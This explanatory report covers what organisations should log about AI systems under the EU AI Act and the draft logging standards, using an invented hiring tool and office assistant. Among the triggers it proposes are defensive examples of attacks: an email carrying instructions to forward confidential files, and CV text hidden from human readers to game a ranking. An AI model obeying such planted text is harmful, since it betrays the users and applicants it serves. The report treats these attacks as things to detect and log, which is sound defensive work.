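# What an organisation should log about its AI systems

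## What an AI system log is and who must keep one

An AI system log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what an AI system received, what it produced and did, and what people did with the result. Engineers have kept logs of ordinary software for decades, mostly to find out why something broke. More people have reason to consult the logs of AI systems. A job applicant may want to know how a program scored her, an auditor whether it scores men and women alike, and a security team what an AI office assistant did with a customer file. They can't answer these questions from the program code alone, because a trained model's behaviour depends on its training data and on what each user enters.

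The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires logging for high-risk systems, which are subject to the Act's main duties and include systems used in hiring, credit and medical devices. For most other systems, the Act leaves logging up to the organisation. Specialists disagree about what to log. Some analyse the risks and record the events relevant to them, while others want enough detail to reconstruct every decision. Some care most about what people did with the output. Data protection lawyers prefer to keep as little personal data in the log as possible. Logging also costs money, takes up storage and can slow a system down, so recording everything is rarely practical.

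### A hiring tool and a staff assistant

This report uses two invented systems as examples throughout. One is a hiring tool that a company buys from a vendor. It ranks 12,000 job applications a year, and a recruiter looks at the ranking and decides whom to interview. The other is a staff assistant, a chatbot that answers 100,000 prompts a month from employees and can also take actions in company software, such as sending an email, changing a customer record or booking a room.

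The assistant handles 1.2 million prompts a year, a hundred times the number of applications. With one entry for each application, six months of the hiring tool's log would hold about 6,000 entries, which a determined auditor could read. The assistant's log for the same period would hold 600,000 entries for prompts alone, plus those for emails and changed records. Although the hiring tool's log is smaller, each entry in it concerns someone's chance of a job.

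### Events, entries and triggers

An event is a change of state or circumstances in or around an AI system, such as a new model version or the arrival of a new group of users. *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, from VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, describes how the draft European standard also separates changes inside the system (sensor values, performance, data) from changes outside it (users, environment). An expected change that fails to happen is also an event. If the hiring tool should receive a file of new applications every night and one night nothing arrives, the missing file is an event, but the system will record it only if some part of it checks for the file.

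A log entry is a single record in a log, and a trigger is the condition that causes the system to write one. If an event has no trigger, the system doesn't log it, however serious it is. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* reproduces the November 2025 text of ISO/IEC 24970, a draft standard from the two main international standards bodies. Under that draft, logging can run continuously, as with a stream of performance readings, follow a schedule, respond to an event such as an error, or start when a value crosses a threshold.

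The logging component detects events and writes, filters and stores the log entries. It can be part of the AI system or a separate service connected to it. This matters to a company that buys its software, because where the component stores its entries largely determines who can read them.

Logs also mix content with metadata. Content is the text, images or data that went into the system or came out of it, such as a CV, a prompt or an answer. Metadata is information about that content, such as the time, the account, the file size and the model version. An organisation can keep one without the other, and many arguments about privacy depend on which it keeps.

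The draft names five components that an entry can have. It does not make all five compulsory. In the hiring tool, an entry for one ranking might look like this:

| Component | Specimen value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-11-17T09:42:08+01:00 | When the tool produced the ranking, with the time zone |
| Source | ranking-service, model version 4.2.1 | Which part of the system wrote the entry |
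| Event code | inference.rank | The type of event, here a model output |
| Payload | Application A-58213; vacancy V-0417; score 0.71; rank 31 of 240; CV at reference D-90377 | The data about this event |
| Severity | Information | How urgent the event is; an error would rank higher |

The time follows ISO 8601, the international date format that iTeh Standards' draft recommends. Recording it to the second is precise enough for a recruiter's morning of work. But the staff assistant might take four actions within one second, and an investigator who needed to know which came first would want finer timestamps or a reliable order of entries.

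The payload in the specimen holds a pointer to the CV, not the CV itself. This keeps the log small and the applicant's history out of it, but the pointer is useful only while the CV file exists. The entry also doesn't record what the recruiter does. If she moves the applicant from rank 31 onto the shortlist, a second entry has to record the move, with her account as the source, an event code for an override (a human decision to change, reject or reverse the output) and the same application number in the payload. A reader can then link the two entries by the shared number. This is a small example of traceability, the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning at a given time.

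### Logging, monitoring and technical documentation

Logging and monitoring are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Monitoring is continuing observation of a system by people or tools. The draft definition in iTeh Standards adds that the aim is to detect relevant events, and lists malfunctions, cyberattacks and abnormal use as situations that can call for monitoring. If a company logs every ranking for a year but nobody opens the file, it isn't monitoring the tool. A recruiter can also monitor the tool without leaving a log, by noticing odd rankings on her screen.

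Logs are one input for monitoring, and monitoring can also add entries to the log. For example, a program that tracks the hiring tool's scores might detect that the average has dropped and record that finding. An organisation that has only set up storage for its logs still needs to set up monitoring, which is the harder part.

Technical documentation is a separate record that describes how the provider designed and tested the system. Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider to draw it up before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date, and Article 18 requires the provider to keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. A log records individual events from when the system starts running, and under the Act it must be kept for at least six months. An investigator usually needs both, since an event code such as "inference.rank" is hard to interpret without the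 document that explains it.

### The chain of duties in the AI Act

The Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. For the hiring tool, the vendor is the provider and the recruiting company is the deployer. A company that built the same tool for its own use would be both and have both sets of duties.

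The chain starts with the provider. Under Article 12(1), as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives it, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. This is a duty to build a capability. Article 12(2) then names three purposes that the recorded events must serve:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may undergo a substantial modification;
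- helping the provider to follow the system's performance after sale, which the Act calls post-market monitoring;
- letting the deployer monitor the system in operation.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If the recruiting company stopped reading the rankings and automatically rejected everyone below rank 100, that might well be a substantial modification.

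Article 12 sets a minimum list of events to log only for certain biometric systems, so the vendor of a hiring tool must work out which events serve the three purposes.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial law must keep the logs as part of the records they already keep under that law.

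Article 12 requires that the system be able to log, and Articles 19 and 26(6) require someone to keep the logs it generates, but no provision explicitly requires the deployer to leave logging switched on. Article 26(1) creates that duty only indirectly, by requiring deployers to follow the provider's instructions, so a provider that wants the log to exist should state in those instructions that logging must stay on.

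As well as keeping logs, the deployer must monitor the system on the basis of its instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider (Article 26(5), set out in full in the European Commission's *Article 26*). If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. The deployer has further reporting duties if there is a serious incident.

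Under Article 72, the vendor, as provider, must collect, document and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, so that it can judge whether the system still complies with the Act. The vendor of a hiring tool can see its own rankings but not whom its customers interviewed or hired. Under Article 72, deployers "may" provide such data, and Article 26(5) obliges them to inform the vendor, but neither article requires them to hand over a log. A vendor that wants its customers' override data will probably have to ask for it in the contract.

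Article 79 defines "risk", the term on which much of the chain depends. It borrows "product presenting a risk" from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance and applies it to AI systems to the extent that they endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the same article, an authority with sufficient reason to suspect such a risk evaluates the system. If it finds a breach, it orders the provider or another responsible party to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. Logs from the preceding months may by then be the best evidence available.

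The high-risk logging duties do not apply to the staff assistant while it drafts letters and books rooms. Under Article 25, however, an organisation that changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider and takes on the provider's duties. A personnel department that set up the assistant to rank applicants would probably make its organisation the provider. It is less clear whether one manager pasting a few CVs into the chat would do so. Article 79 covers AI systems in general, so an authority could examine the assistant whether or not it counts as high-risk.

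### When the vendor holds the logs

Providers and deployers must keep logs only when the logs are "under their control". Article 21 uses the same phrase when it gives authorities access to a provider's logs. The Act does not define the phrase, and there appears to be no official interpretation. It is therefore unclear whether the deployer of the hiring tool controls its log, since the vendor runs the software and stores the log on its own servers.

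"Control" could mean possession, in which case the vendor keeps the log for six months under Article 19 and the recruiting company has nothing to keep. It could also mean the power to obtain a log or decide on its deletion, and then an export button in the company's administrator account might be enough for Article 26(6) to apply. The phrase "to the extent" suggests that a company can control some parts of a log and not others. Planning for the wider reading is safer, because a company that could have exported its logs but let them be deleted would find that hard to defend if an applicant complained in the fifth month.

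Article 26(5) has no such limit, so the deployer must monitor the hiring tool even if it holds no logs. Supporting that monitoring is one of the three purposes of logging listed in Article 12(2), and Article 13(3)(f) requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Neither provision clearly entitles the deployer to a copy of everything the vendor records, so the purchase contract has to provide for access. It should specify which entries the company can export and in what format, how long the vendor keeps the rest, and what happens to them when the contract ends.

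The vendor may rent the underlying language model from another firm, which keeps logs on its own servers. Article 19 does not bind that firm, because it is not the provider of the hiring tool. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement that gives the vendor the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act, and the vendor would have to secure any necessary logs in that agreement.

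The other record is the recruiter's decision. Article 26(6) covers logs that the high-risk system generates automatically. If the recruiter works in the company's separate applicant database, the article arguably doesn't cover her choices. The company could then fully meet its duty to keep logs and still be unable to show whether anyone ever disagreed with the ranking.

### The dates, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

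The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026) reports that the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. According to the text from the Council of the EU (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The same text says the reason for the delay is the late arrival of standards, guidance and national authorities.

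The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 12, 19 and 26. Articles 72 and 79 are in Chapter IX and still apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. Article 72 will probably have little practical effect until the end of 2027, because the rules that make a system high-risk and the requirements a provider would check it against are also postponed. Article 79 does not depend on the high-risk label in the same way.

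The amendment did not change the wording of the logging articles (Articles 12, 19, 26(5), 26(6) and 79(1)), according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the whole Act. The amendment did change Article 72(3), which had required the European Commission to set a binding template for the provider's monitoring plan by February 2026. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

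Two other provisions could still narrow the logging duties. A new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product law protects people equally well, and to limit the Act's requirements for those products accordingly. The Commission can limit Articles 12 and 19, among others. This could affect a maker of medical devices, but it does not affect the hiring tool.

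Under the rule for older systems in the Council of the EU text, a vendor that lawfully put at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the new date can supply further units of that model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change ends the exemption. A company that buys an established hiring tool in 2028 should therefore check whether the logging rules apply to that tool.

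### Where the two logging standards stand

The Act gives the purposes of logging but doesn't list the events to log, leaving that detail to standards. Two are in development: ISO/IEC 24970, which is international, and its European companion, prEN 18229-1, which comes from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC and is meant to support the Act directly. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification, and the European one builds on it and maps it to the Act. Once the EU cites a European standard of this kind in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means that an authority assumes at the outset that the provider has met the legal requirements the standard covers.

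Neither text was final in early June 2026. Voting on the earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 closed in February 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, an entry in the catalogue of ISS, the Serbian standards body. Smith reported that the standard had reached the final draft stage by 5 June, and StandICT.eu's entry of the same title still lists it as a final draft. The European text went out for public enquiry on 28 May 2026, and ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 27 July as the closing date for the vote. That entry still shows the enquiry as open, and neither catalogue records the publication of a finished standard.

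CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the enquiry draft, cites ISO/IEC 24970 and standards on risk management and quality management among the documents whose content forms part of its own requirements. A late change to ISO/IEC 24970 could therefore change what the European draft requires. The draft also carries a warning that it may change without notice and that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard.

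The quality management standard, EN 18286, is further along. BSI, the British standards body, published its edition in July 2026, according to *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* (Lagonsin, 2026). The hiring tool's vendor can therefore organise its quality system around a finished standard, but for the logs it has two drafts to work from and a year to go.

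## The first view: choose the events from a risk analysis

The AI Act states the purposes of a high-risk system's log but leaves the provider to choose which events to record. The committees drafting the logging standards want the provider to base that choice on a risk analysis, as does Spain's AI supervisor in its guide to logging, AESIA (2025). The provider first lists the ways the system could harm people, then logs the events that would show such harm happening or about to happen. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so a rare but deadly fault can be more important to log than a common nuisance.

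### Why start from risk

Article 12(2), in the English text at Better Regulation, calls for a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". A hiring tool and an insulin pump can both be high-risk systems, but they can harm people in such different ways that a single list of events to log would not suit either.

The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 in iTeh Standards makes risk the "primary driver" of the monitoring and control that logs support. It requires an organisation to consider risk when deciding which events the system should detect, which events are relevant, and which relevant events to log. Suppose an applicant sends the hiring tool a CV in Polish. The tool can detect this only if it has a language check. The event is relevant if the vendor tested the tool only on English and German CVs, because nobody then knows how reliable the score is. The vendor must still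 decide whether to log the event, because it could instead have the tool pass the CV to the recruiter unscored.

Risk also affects how often a system logs. The draft's example is a cyberattack, during which a system might record its inputs and outputs more often than usual.

This approach is also practical, because logging everything is expensive and most of the staff assistant's prompts are harmless. A clumsy sentence in a drafted letter does little damage, because the employee reads the letter before sending it. But a wrong bank account number in a customer record can cost the customer money and go unnoticed for months. Using a risk analysis, the organisation would log every change to a customer record and leave out most of the drafting. Each entry would also have a stated reason, which helps whoever reads it later.

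AESIA's non-binding guide came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a pilot in which companies and authorities worked through the Act's requirements together. AESIA plans to revise the guide to take account of the Digital Omnibus. The guide puts risk management before logging. The provider first lists its measures against each risk, then decides for each measure whether it needs evidence of some event. If so, the provider specifies a log entry and adds the decision to that measure's documentation.

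### From a possible harm to a log entry

The European draft on logging, prEN 18229-1 from CEN-CENELEC, defines the terms for the first part of the analysis. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. The interference can be psychological or economic, and it counts whether or not the person knows about it. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. A security weakness in the system is a hazard only if it is itself a source of harm.

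Getting from there to a working log entry takes seven steps. The example is a single fault in the hiring tool, and the numbers are illustrative.

1. Harm: a qualified applicant loses the chance of an interview.
2. Hazardous situation: the tool reads only part of her CV, perhaps because she used a two-column layout, and scores her on that part.
3. Observable sign: the tool extracts far less text than a page normally holds.
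4. Trigger: extraction returns fewer than 150 words from a full page.
5. Data fields: time, application number, file format, number of words extracted, version of the extraction software, and score.
6. Threshold: five or more such entries in a week raise an alert. The tool handles about 230 applications a week, so this is roughly 2%.
7. Owner: the recruitment coordinator, who has the affected CVs read by hand and reports the fault to the vendor.

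The 150-word limit determines whether the tool writes an entry, and the limit of five a week determines whether it alerts anyone. An entry is almost no burden, so the vendor can set the word limit generously. An alert takes up someone's time, and a coordinator who gets one every day will soon stop opening them. Some events are serious enough to justify an alert every time.

The observable sign is usually the hardest part to identify. If the tool reads only half of a CV, the word count will be too low. But if it reads the whole CV and undervalues ten years of relevant work, the low score looks like any other, and no check on a single application will catch the error. The sign, if there is one, will be a pattern across many applications or a recruiter who disagrees with the score.

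The analysis also depends on an unfinished European standard, prEN 18228 on AI risk management. According to the contents list in CEN-CENELEC (2026), a provider identifies risks by looking at the intended purpose, reasonably foreseeable misuse and the system's characteristics, and then at hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations, before estimating the size of the risks. In July 2026 Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, still listed prEN 18228 as under development.

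### AESIA's five steps

AESIA divides the work differently. For each of the three purposes in Article 12(2), the provider identifies the need for a record, defines its objectives, sets its scope, designs it, and names the people responsible.

"Need" and "objectives" roughly cover the harm and the hazardous situation. "Scope" covers the type of information and how long to keep it, which the seven steps above leave out. "Design" covers the fields, the categories and the software that captures and stores them. AESIA has no separate step for the observable sign, the trigger or the threshold, so an organisation could complete all five steps and still not know when its system should write an entry. The guide does, however, list nineteen common attributes of a record, including a unique identifier, the model version with its configuration, the source of the input data, response times and links to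 other records.

AESIA also gives more detailed advice on responsibility than just naming a single owner. In its example of a system that evaluates employees for promotion, it assigns nine tasks, from assessing what to log to deleting the logs, and one person can hold several of them. It suggests that someone outside the system's development and administration should be in charge of capturing the records.

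The insulin example is the clearest of AESIA's worked cases:

- The need is to detect anything that could endanger the life of a diabetic patient whose insulin the system doses.
- The objectives include spotting significant changes in blood glucose and preventing levels that are dangerously low or high.
- The record contains the time, type and amount of each dose, the glucose level before and after it, interactions with other medicines, and changes in diet or prescription.
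- The system also records an alert when glucose is too low or too high, or when it gives many doses in a short time.
- One team manages the records, and the system's developers answer for their accuracy and integrity.

The method suits this case because doctors understand the danger and a sensor measures it. But AESIA gives no figures for "too low" or "a short time", so a manufacturer would have to get them from clinicians. One objective is to monitor the patient's physical activity, but none of the sample fields records it. The developers also vouch for the integrity of the log, which is evidence about their own product. That is an odd choice, given that the promotion example uses an independent person.

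AESIA's example of facial recognition for staff attendance has a larger gap. Its stated need is to prevent discrimination, and one objective is equal accuracy for all employees. The sample fields include the face image, the result, the confidence level, the camera and the location, but nothing about sex or ethnic origin. An auditor couldn't use those fields to compare error rates between groups without adding information from elsewhere or guessing from the photographs. Working back from the objective to the fields would have exposed the problem, although collecting data on sex or ethnic origin raises other difficulties.

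### The trigger catalogue in ISO/IEC 24970

A team that starts from harms can overlook ordinary technical faults, and a catalogue of common triggers helps to catch them. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 contains one, but only its headings are free to read, not the requirements beneath them. The contents list of the German edition, DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), has the same headings. The later final draft may differ. The examples here apply the headings to the two invented systems.

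The operation of the system itself supplies six triggers:

- Software errors, such as the assistant failing to reach the calendar when an employee books a room.
- Outlier inputs, such as a CV that lists 70 years of work experience.
- Potential attacks, such as an incoming email with text telling the assistant to forward confidential files.
- User requests, such as an instruction to change a customer's address.
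- The outcome of a user request, here whether the address changed.
- User information transmission, which could mean information the system sends to a user or data about users that it passes on.

Logging requests separately from outcomes is useful for a system that takes actions. If the assistant accepts an instruction and then fails halfway, someone who sees only the request in the log could think the customer record is up to date.

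Another group covers automated monitoring for adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, out-of-domain inputs and model drift. An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a model go wrong. An out-of-domain input is of a kind the system was not built for, like the Polish CV, whereas an outlier is an extreme case of a familiar kind. The group also includes a heading on logging how machine learning models are developed, so that auditors can examine the development process.

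These triggers need a detector, and the detector can be wrong. A drift trigger works only after someone has chosen a statistic and a limit for it, and choosing them is itself a problem. If the limit is too loose, scores can fall for a year without producing a log entry, and a reader may assume the system is performing well. It is therefore safer to log the measurement itself at regular intervals, along with any alarm, so that an investigator can later apply a stricter limit to the old figures.

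The catalogue has a single heading for human oversight, which iTeh Standards summarises as manual interventions and audits. Under the draft's definitions, a "controller", which can be an authorised person or another external agent, can take control of a system, release control or transfer it to someone else. These terms fit a driver who takes the wheel from an automated car. For the staff assistant, the nearest equivalent is an employee who stops an email before it goes out. A recruiter who reads a ranking and ignores it doesn't take control of anything, so a literal reading of the definitions could exclude her.

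The catalogue's headings are most useful at the end, when the vendor has worked from harms to triggers and can check for any heading its own list doesn't cover. Starting from the catalogue would be quicker, but it tends to produce a log full of software errors, because those are the easiest triggers to build.

### Event groups and traceability levels in prEN 18229-1

The European draft groups events by the purpose they serve under the Act. The headings in CEN-CENELEC cover:

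- events that support the analysis of hazardous situations relevant to AI systems "presenting a risk";
- other events that support the analysis of hazardous situations that can threaten health, safety or fundamental rights;
- events that indicate a potential substantial modification;
- events for post-market monitoring;
- events that help the deployer to monitor the system in operation.

The two headings about hazardous situations overlap. One way to tell them apart is to use the legal definition, under which a product "presents a risk" only when the danger goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. A hiring tool that misreads one CV may harm that applicant without meeting this definition, but a fault that garbles every CV written with a particular screen reader might well meet it, because it would shut out blind applicants.

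Sorting events by purpose also brings in some that are not dangerous in themselves. For example, a new model version belongs in the log because it might be a substantial modification, and because anyone comparing scores from March and April needs to know that the model changed in between.

The draft's logging requirements also depend on the kind of harm. The provider must determine a level of traceability appropriate to the intended purpose, then check its hazardous situations against a table of characteristics, each of which adds requirements. The public text breaks off in the first row of that table, which covers irreversible harm. If a hazardous situation could cause such harm, the provider must ensure that the logs are kept until the harm can be identified and attributed.

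For some systems this would mean keeping logs for far longer than the Act's minimum of six months. If an AI system overlooks a tumour on a scan, the patient may not find out until three years later. A severe insulin overdose can also do permanent damage, but doctors will usually know within hours. The requirement therefore depends on how long a harm takes to discover and whether anyone can undo it. The harm to a rejected job applicant can be only partly undone, because she can apply elsewhere but that particular job is gone. She may suspect discrimination only when she hears months later who got it.

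Neither draft is a safe basis for a detailed specification yet. The catalogue entries give 30 May 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European adoption of ISO/IEC 24970, about six months before the duties for hiring tools apply. The European text may change less than its draft status suggests. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards that lets the standards bodies skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and defer comments to the next version. If they use it here, the May 2026 text could become the standard largely unchanged.

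Limited access makes the drafts harder for outsiders to judge. An applicants' association or a small vendor would have to buy the texts to see which events they require. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had raised with the European Commission how standards bodies develop these standards.

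### Minimum requirements that do not wait for a risk analysis

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, includes a control on event logs (A.6.2.8). The organisation must decide which phases of an AI system's life cycle to log, and must keep event logs at least while the system is in use. The control does not list compulsory events, but the accompanying guidance suggests recording the date and time of each use, the data the system worked on, and outputs outside the intended range.

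Even this minimum is somewhat flexible, because an organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2026) records that the standard was adopted in Europe in 2026. Adoption alone gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The quality management standard, EN 18286, does give this presumption now that the Official Journal cites it. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

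The Act itself contains only one fixed list of things to log. Article 12(3), which AESIA reprints in full, applies to remote biometric identification systems. These identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing biometric data such as faces with a reference database. The system must be able to record at least:

- the start and end date and time of each use;
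- the reference database against which it checked the input;
- the input data for which the search led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item refers to Article 14(5), which bars the deployer from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

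Legislators had a good reason to fix these items in advance. A false match can lead police to detain an innocent person, and the four items let an investigator find out which image caused it and who confirmed it. But the list covers only false matches. If the system fails to recognise a missing child, the minimum doesn't require it to keep the image, because the search produced no match. To measure missed matches, a deployer would have to go beyond the list, probably by testing the system with faces it knows are in the database, since storing every passing face would create a much bigger privacy problem.

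"Each use" also needs interpretation. prEN 18229-1 defines operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people. Under that definition, a station camera that runs from six in the morning until midnight has one use a day, and its start and end times give little information about any particular search.

AESIA applies the list to its staff attendance system, but the list may not always apply to such systems. Cameras that identify workers as they walk through a gate could meet the definition, but a terminal where an employee stops and presents her face might not, because she takes an active part.

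### Eight events for the hiring tool

The table takes the hiring tool through the method. The trigger column also contains the observable sign, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| Trigger | Hazardous situation and harm | Data fields | Alert threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No file of new applications by 06:00 | The recruiter chooses from an incomplete list and late entrants lose their chance | Expected time; time and size of the last file | Every case | Company's IT operations |
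| Fewer than 150 words extracted from a full page | The tool scores an applicant on part of her CV | Application number; file format; word count; software version; score | Five a week | Recruitment coordinator |
| CV in a language the vendor has not tested | The score is unreliable and a good applicant may rank low | Application number; language; score | Every case | Recruiter for the vacancy |
| CV contains text that human readers cannot see | An applicant manipulates the ranking and pushes others down | Application number; file reference; detection rule; score | Every case | Vendor's security team |
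| Model version or ranking setting changes | Applicants get different treatment from a version nobody has checked | Old and new value; time; account | Every case | Company's system owner |
| Monthly check finds a gap in shortlisting rates between men and women above the set limit | The tool, the recruiter or both may be discriminating | Period; group totals; rates; limit | Every case | Head of human resources |
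| Application rejected although no recruiter opened it | The ranking has become an automatic decision | Application number; rank; time; account or rule that rejected it | Every case | Head of recruitment |
| Recruiter moves an applicant up or down | One correction may point to an error that affects others | Application number; old and new position; account; reason | Five with the same reason in a month | Company's system owner |

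The vendor can build the triggers for unreadable text, untested languages, hidden text and new versions, because these happen inside its software. It may not be able to see rejections made in the company's own applicant database. The monthly comparison needs a choice of measure and data on applicants' sex, which the ranking log should not normally contain. A company that leaves the whole analysis to the vendor will probably log the technical events but few of the ones about its own recruiters.

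The table also shows how selective the method is. Suppose that one application in twenty sets off at least one trigger. The other 11,400 applications a year would then leave no entry of their own. If one of those applicants asked why the tool had placed her 31st out of 240, the company would have nothing to show her. The vendor can avoid this by treating an unexplained ranking as a hazard, or by using the catalogue's trigger for the outcome of a user request, which would record every ranking. That would cost little for 12,000 applications a year, but the choice is harder for the assistant's 1.2 million prompts.

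### Risks that nobody foresaw

Suppose a job site changes its export format in March and drops the end dates of past jobs. The hiring tool then treats every job as having lasted a month, so applicants from that site appear to have almost no experience and fall in the ranking. The CVs still arrive on time, in English, with plenty of text, and the model version stays the same. None of the eight triggers fires unless the fault widens the gap between men and women or recruiters begin correcting it by hand.

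The main weakness of choosing events by risk is that developers and others "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", as the ISO committee acknowledges in the introduction to its draft. The committee adds that an event's relevance can shift with users' needs, operating conditions or interactions with other AI systems, and that it is often unclear whether a system can adjust its own logging or a person has to do it.

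The wording also differs in a way that could matter in court. Article 12(2) refers to situations in which the system may present a risk in the Act's legal sense, while the ISO draft refers to situations that can present a risk "according to the risk management process". Read narrowly, the ISO wording covers only risks that the provider's own process has identified. By contrast, a note in prEN 18229-1 points out that the provider may not have identified the relevant risks before selling the system. A provider would be unwise to argue that an event was irrelevant because its analysis had missed it.

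The provider also has an interest in the result. According to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. If a vendor concludes that the risk of misreading CVs is acceptably small, it has less reason to log misread CVs, and without the log it is unlikely to learn if it was wrong. Under the ISO draft, the provider must explain and justify its selection criteria in the technical documentation, which at least gives an outsider something to challenge.

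Defenders of the risk-based view reply that the analysis should never be finished. prEN 18229-1 has a subclause on "continual reassessment of events to log". AESIA likewise advises providers to repeat the whole evaluation at intervals that match how often the system and its surroundings change, because a change of context alters the risk analysis and the risk analysis determines the log. Several things should prompt a fresh look:

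- The system changes. If the staff assistant gains the power to issue refunds, it can cause a kind of loss that the original analysis did not consider.
- The use or the people change, for instance when the company begins hiring in another country or recruits school leavers for the first time.
- Someone complains, or an incident occurs, and the log cannot explain it. The investigator should write down which entry would have helped.
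- A trigger never fires, or fires all the time. Silence may mean that all is well or that the trigger is broken.
- News arrives from outside, such as a fault at another customer of the same vendor or a newly published way to attack such systems.
- A fixed date comes round. Once a year may be enough for the hiring tool, while an assistant that gets new functions every few weeks needs more frequent reviews.

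Reassessment works well for future applicants. If the company discovers the missing end dates in September and adds a trigger, the log will record the fault from then on. But the company won't be able to identify the people who lost out between March and September unless it happens to have kept their CVs and scores.

Complaints also miss harm that nobody notices. An applicant who never learns why she ranked low has no reason to complain, yet prEN 18229-1 explicitly counts harm that the victim is unaware of. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to the kind of harm a hiring tool is most likely to cause.

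One inexpensive remedy is to log a random sample of ordinary cases in full, without tying them to any particular risk. A sample of one application in fifty would give the company 240 a year. If a tenth of all applicants came through the faulty job site, about two a month would appear in the sample, each with a career that seemed to have lasted only a few months. A reviewer who compared those entries with the original CVs could find the fault without knowing to look for it.

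## The second view: record enough to reconstruct every decision

A random sample of one application in fifty can expose a fault that affects many people, but it is little help to an applicant who disputes her ranking, because it probably left her out. Researchers in AI forensics (the investigation of AI systems after something has gone wrong) and auditable decision-making want systems to record every decision in enough detail to reconstruct it later.

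### Why record decisions that nobody has questioned

Nobody knows in advance which of the 12,000 rankings will lead to a complaint, and when the complaint arrives it is too late to start logging. The problem is worse for agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that an agent combines tools, data and other services while it runs, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. Their paper, which draws on 23 experts, is about what an organisation should report when someone attacks an agent.

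Solozobov (2026) says in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that many organisations comply with the rules on paper but still can't explain a disputed decision. He separates evidence that a process took place from evidence that lets an outsider judge whether the process was adequate. A log entry showing that the recruiter opened the ranking at 09:42 is only evidence that a process took place. To judge the decision, an outsider would also need the CV, the score, the model version and any cut-off applied.

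The idea comes from aviation, where flight recorders have helped investigators explain crashes since the mid-twentieth century. In 2017 the robotics researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" that would continuously record a robot's sensor readings and internal state. A flight recorder can overwrite its oldest data because a crash is obvious at once, but a wrong ranking can go unnoticed for months, so records of rankings have to be kept longer.

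### The fields a reconstruction needs

| What to record | Example | What remains unclear without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The CV text as the hiring tool extracted it; the employee's prompt | Whether the fault lay in the data or in the system |
| Output | The score and rank; the assistant's exact words | What the recruiter or employee saw |
| Model and configuration version | Model 4.2.1; the cut-off score | Whether an update changed the result |
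| System instructions | The standing text that tells the assistant how to behave | Whether the company's own instructions caused the error |
| Retrieved documents | The refund policy as it read that day | Whether the assistant relied on an outdated page |
| Tool calls and their results | A change of address and the database's reply | Whether the action succeeded |
| Permissions in force | The employee's role; the assistant's access rights | Whether the assistant was allowed to act |
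| Links between entries | A run number; the earlier entry that led to this one | Which document led to which action |

Logging failed tool calls matters as much as logging successful ones. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history before giving advice. When the order system limits the number of requests, the agent can't get the history and gives generic advice instead. An investigator who saw only the conversation might blame the model.

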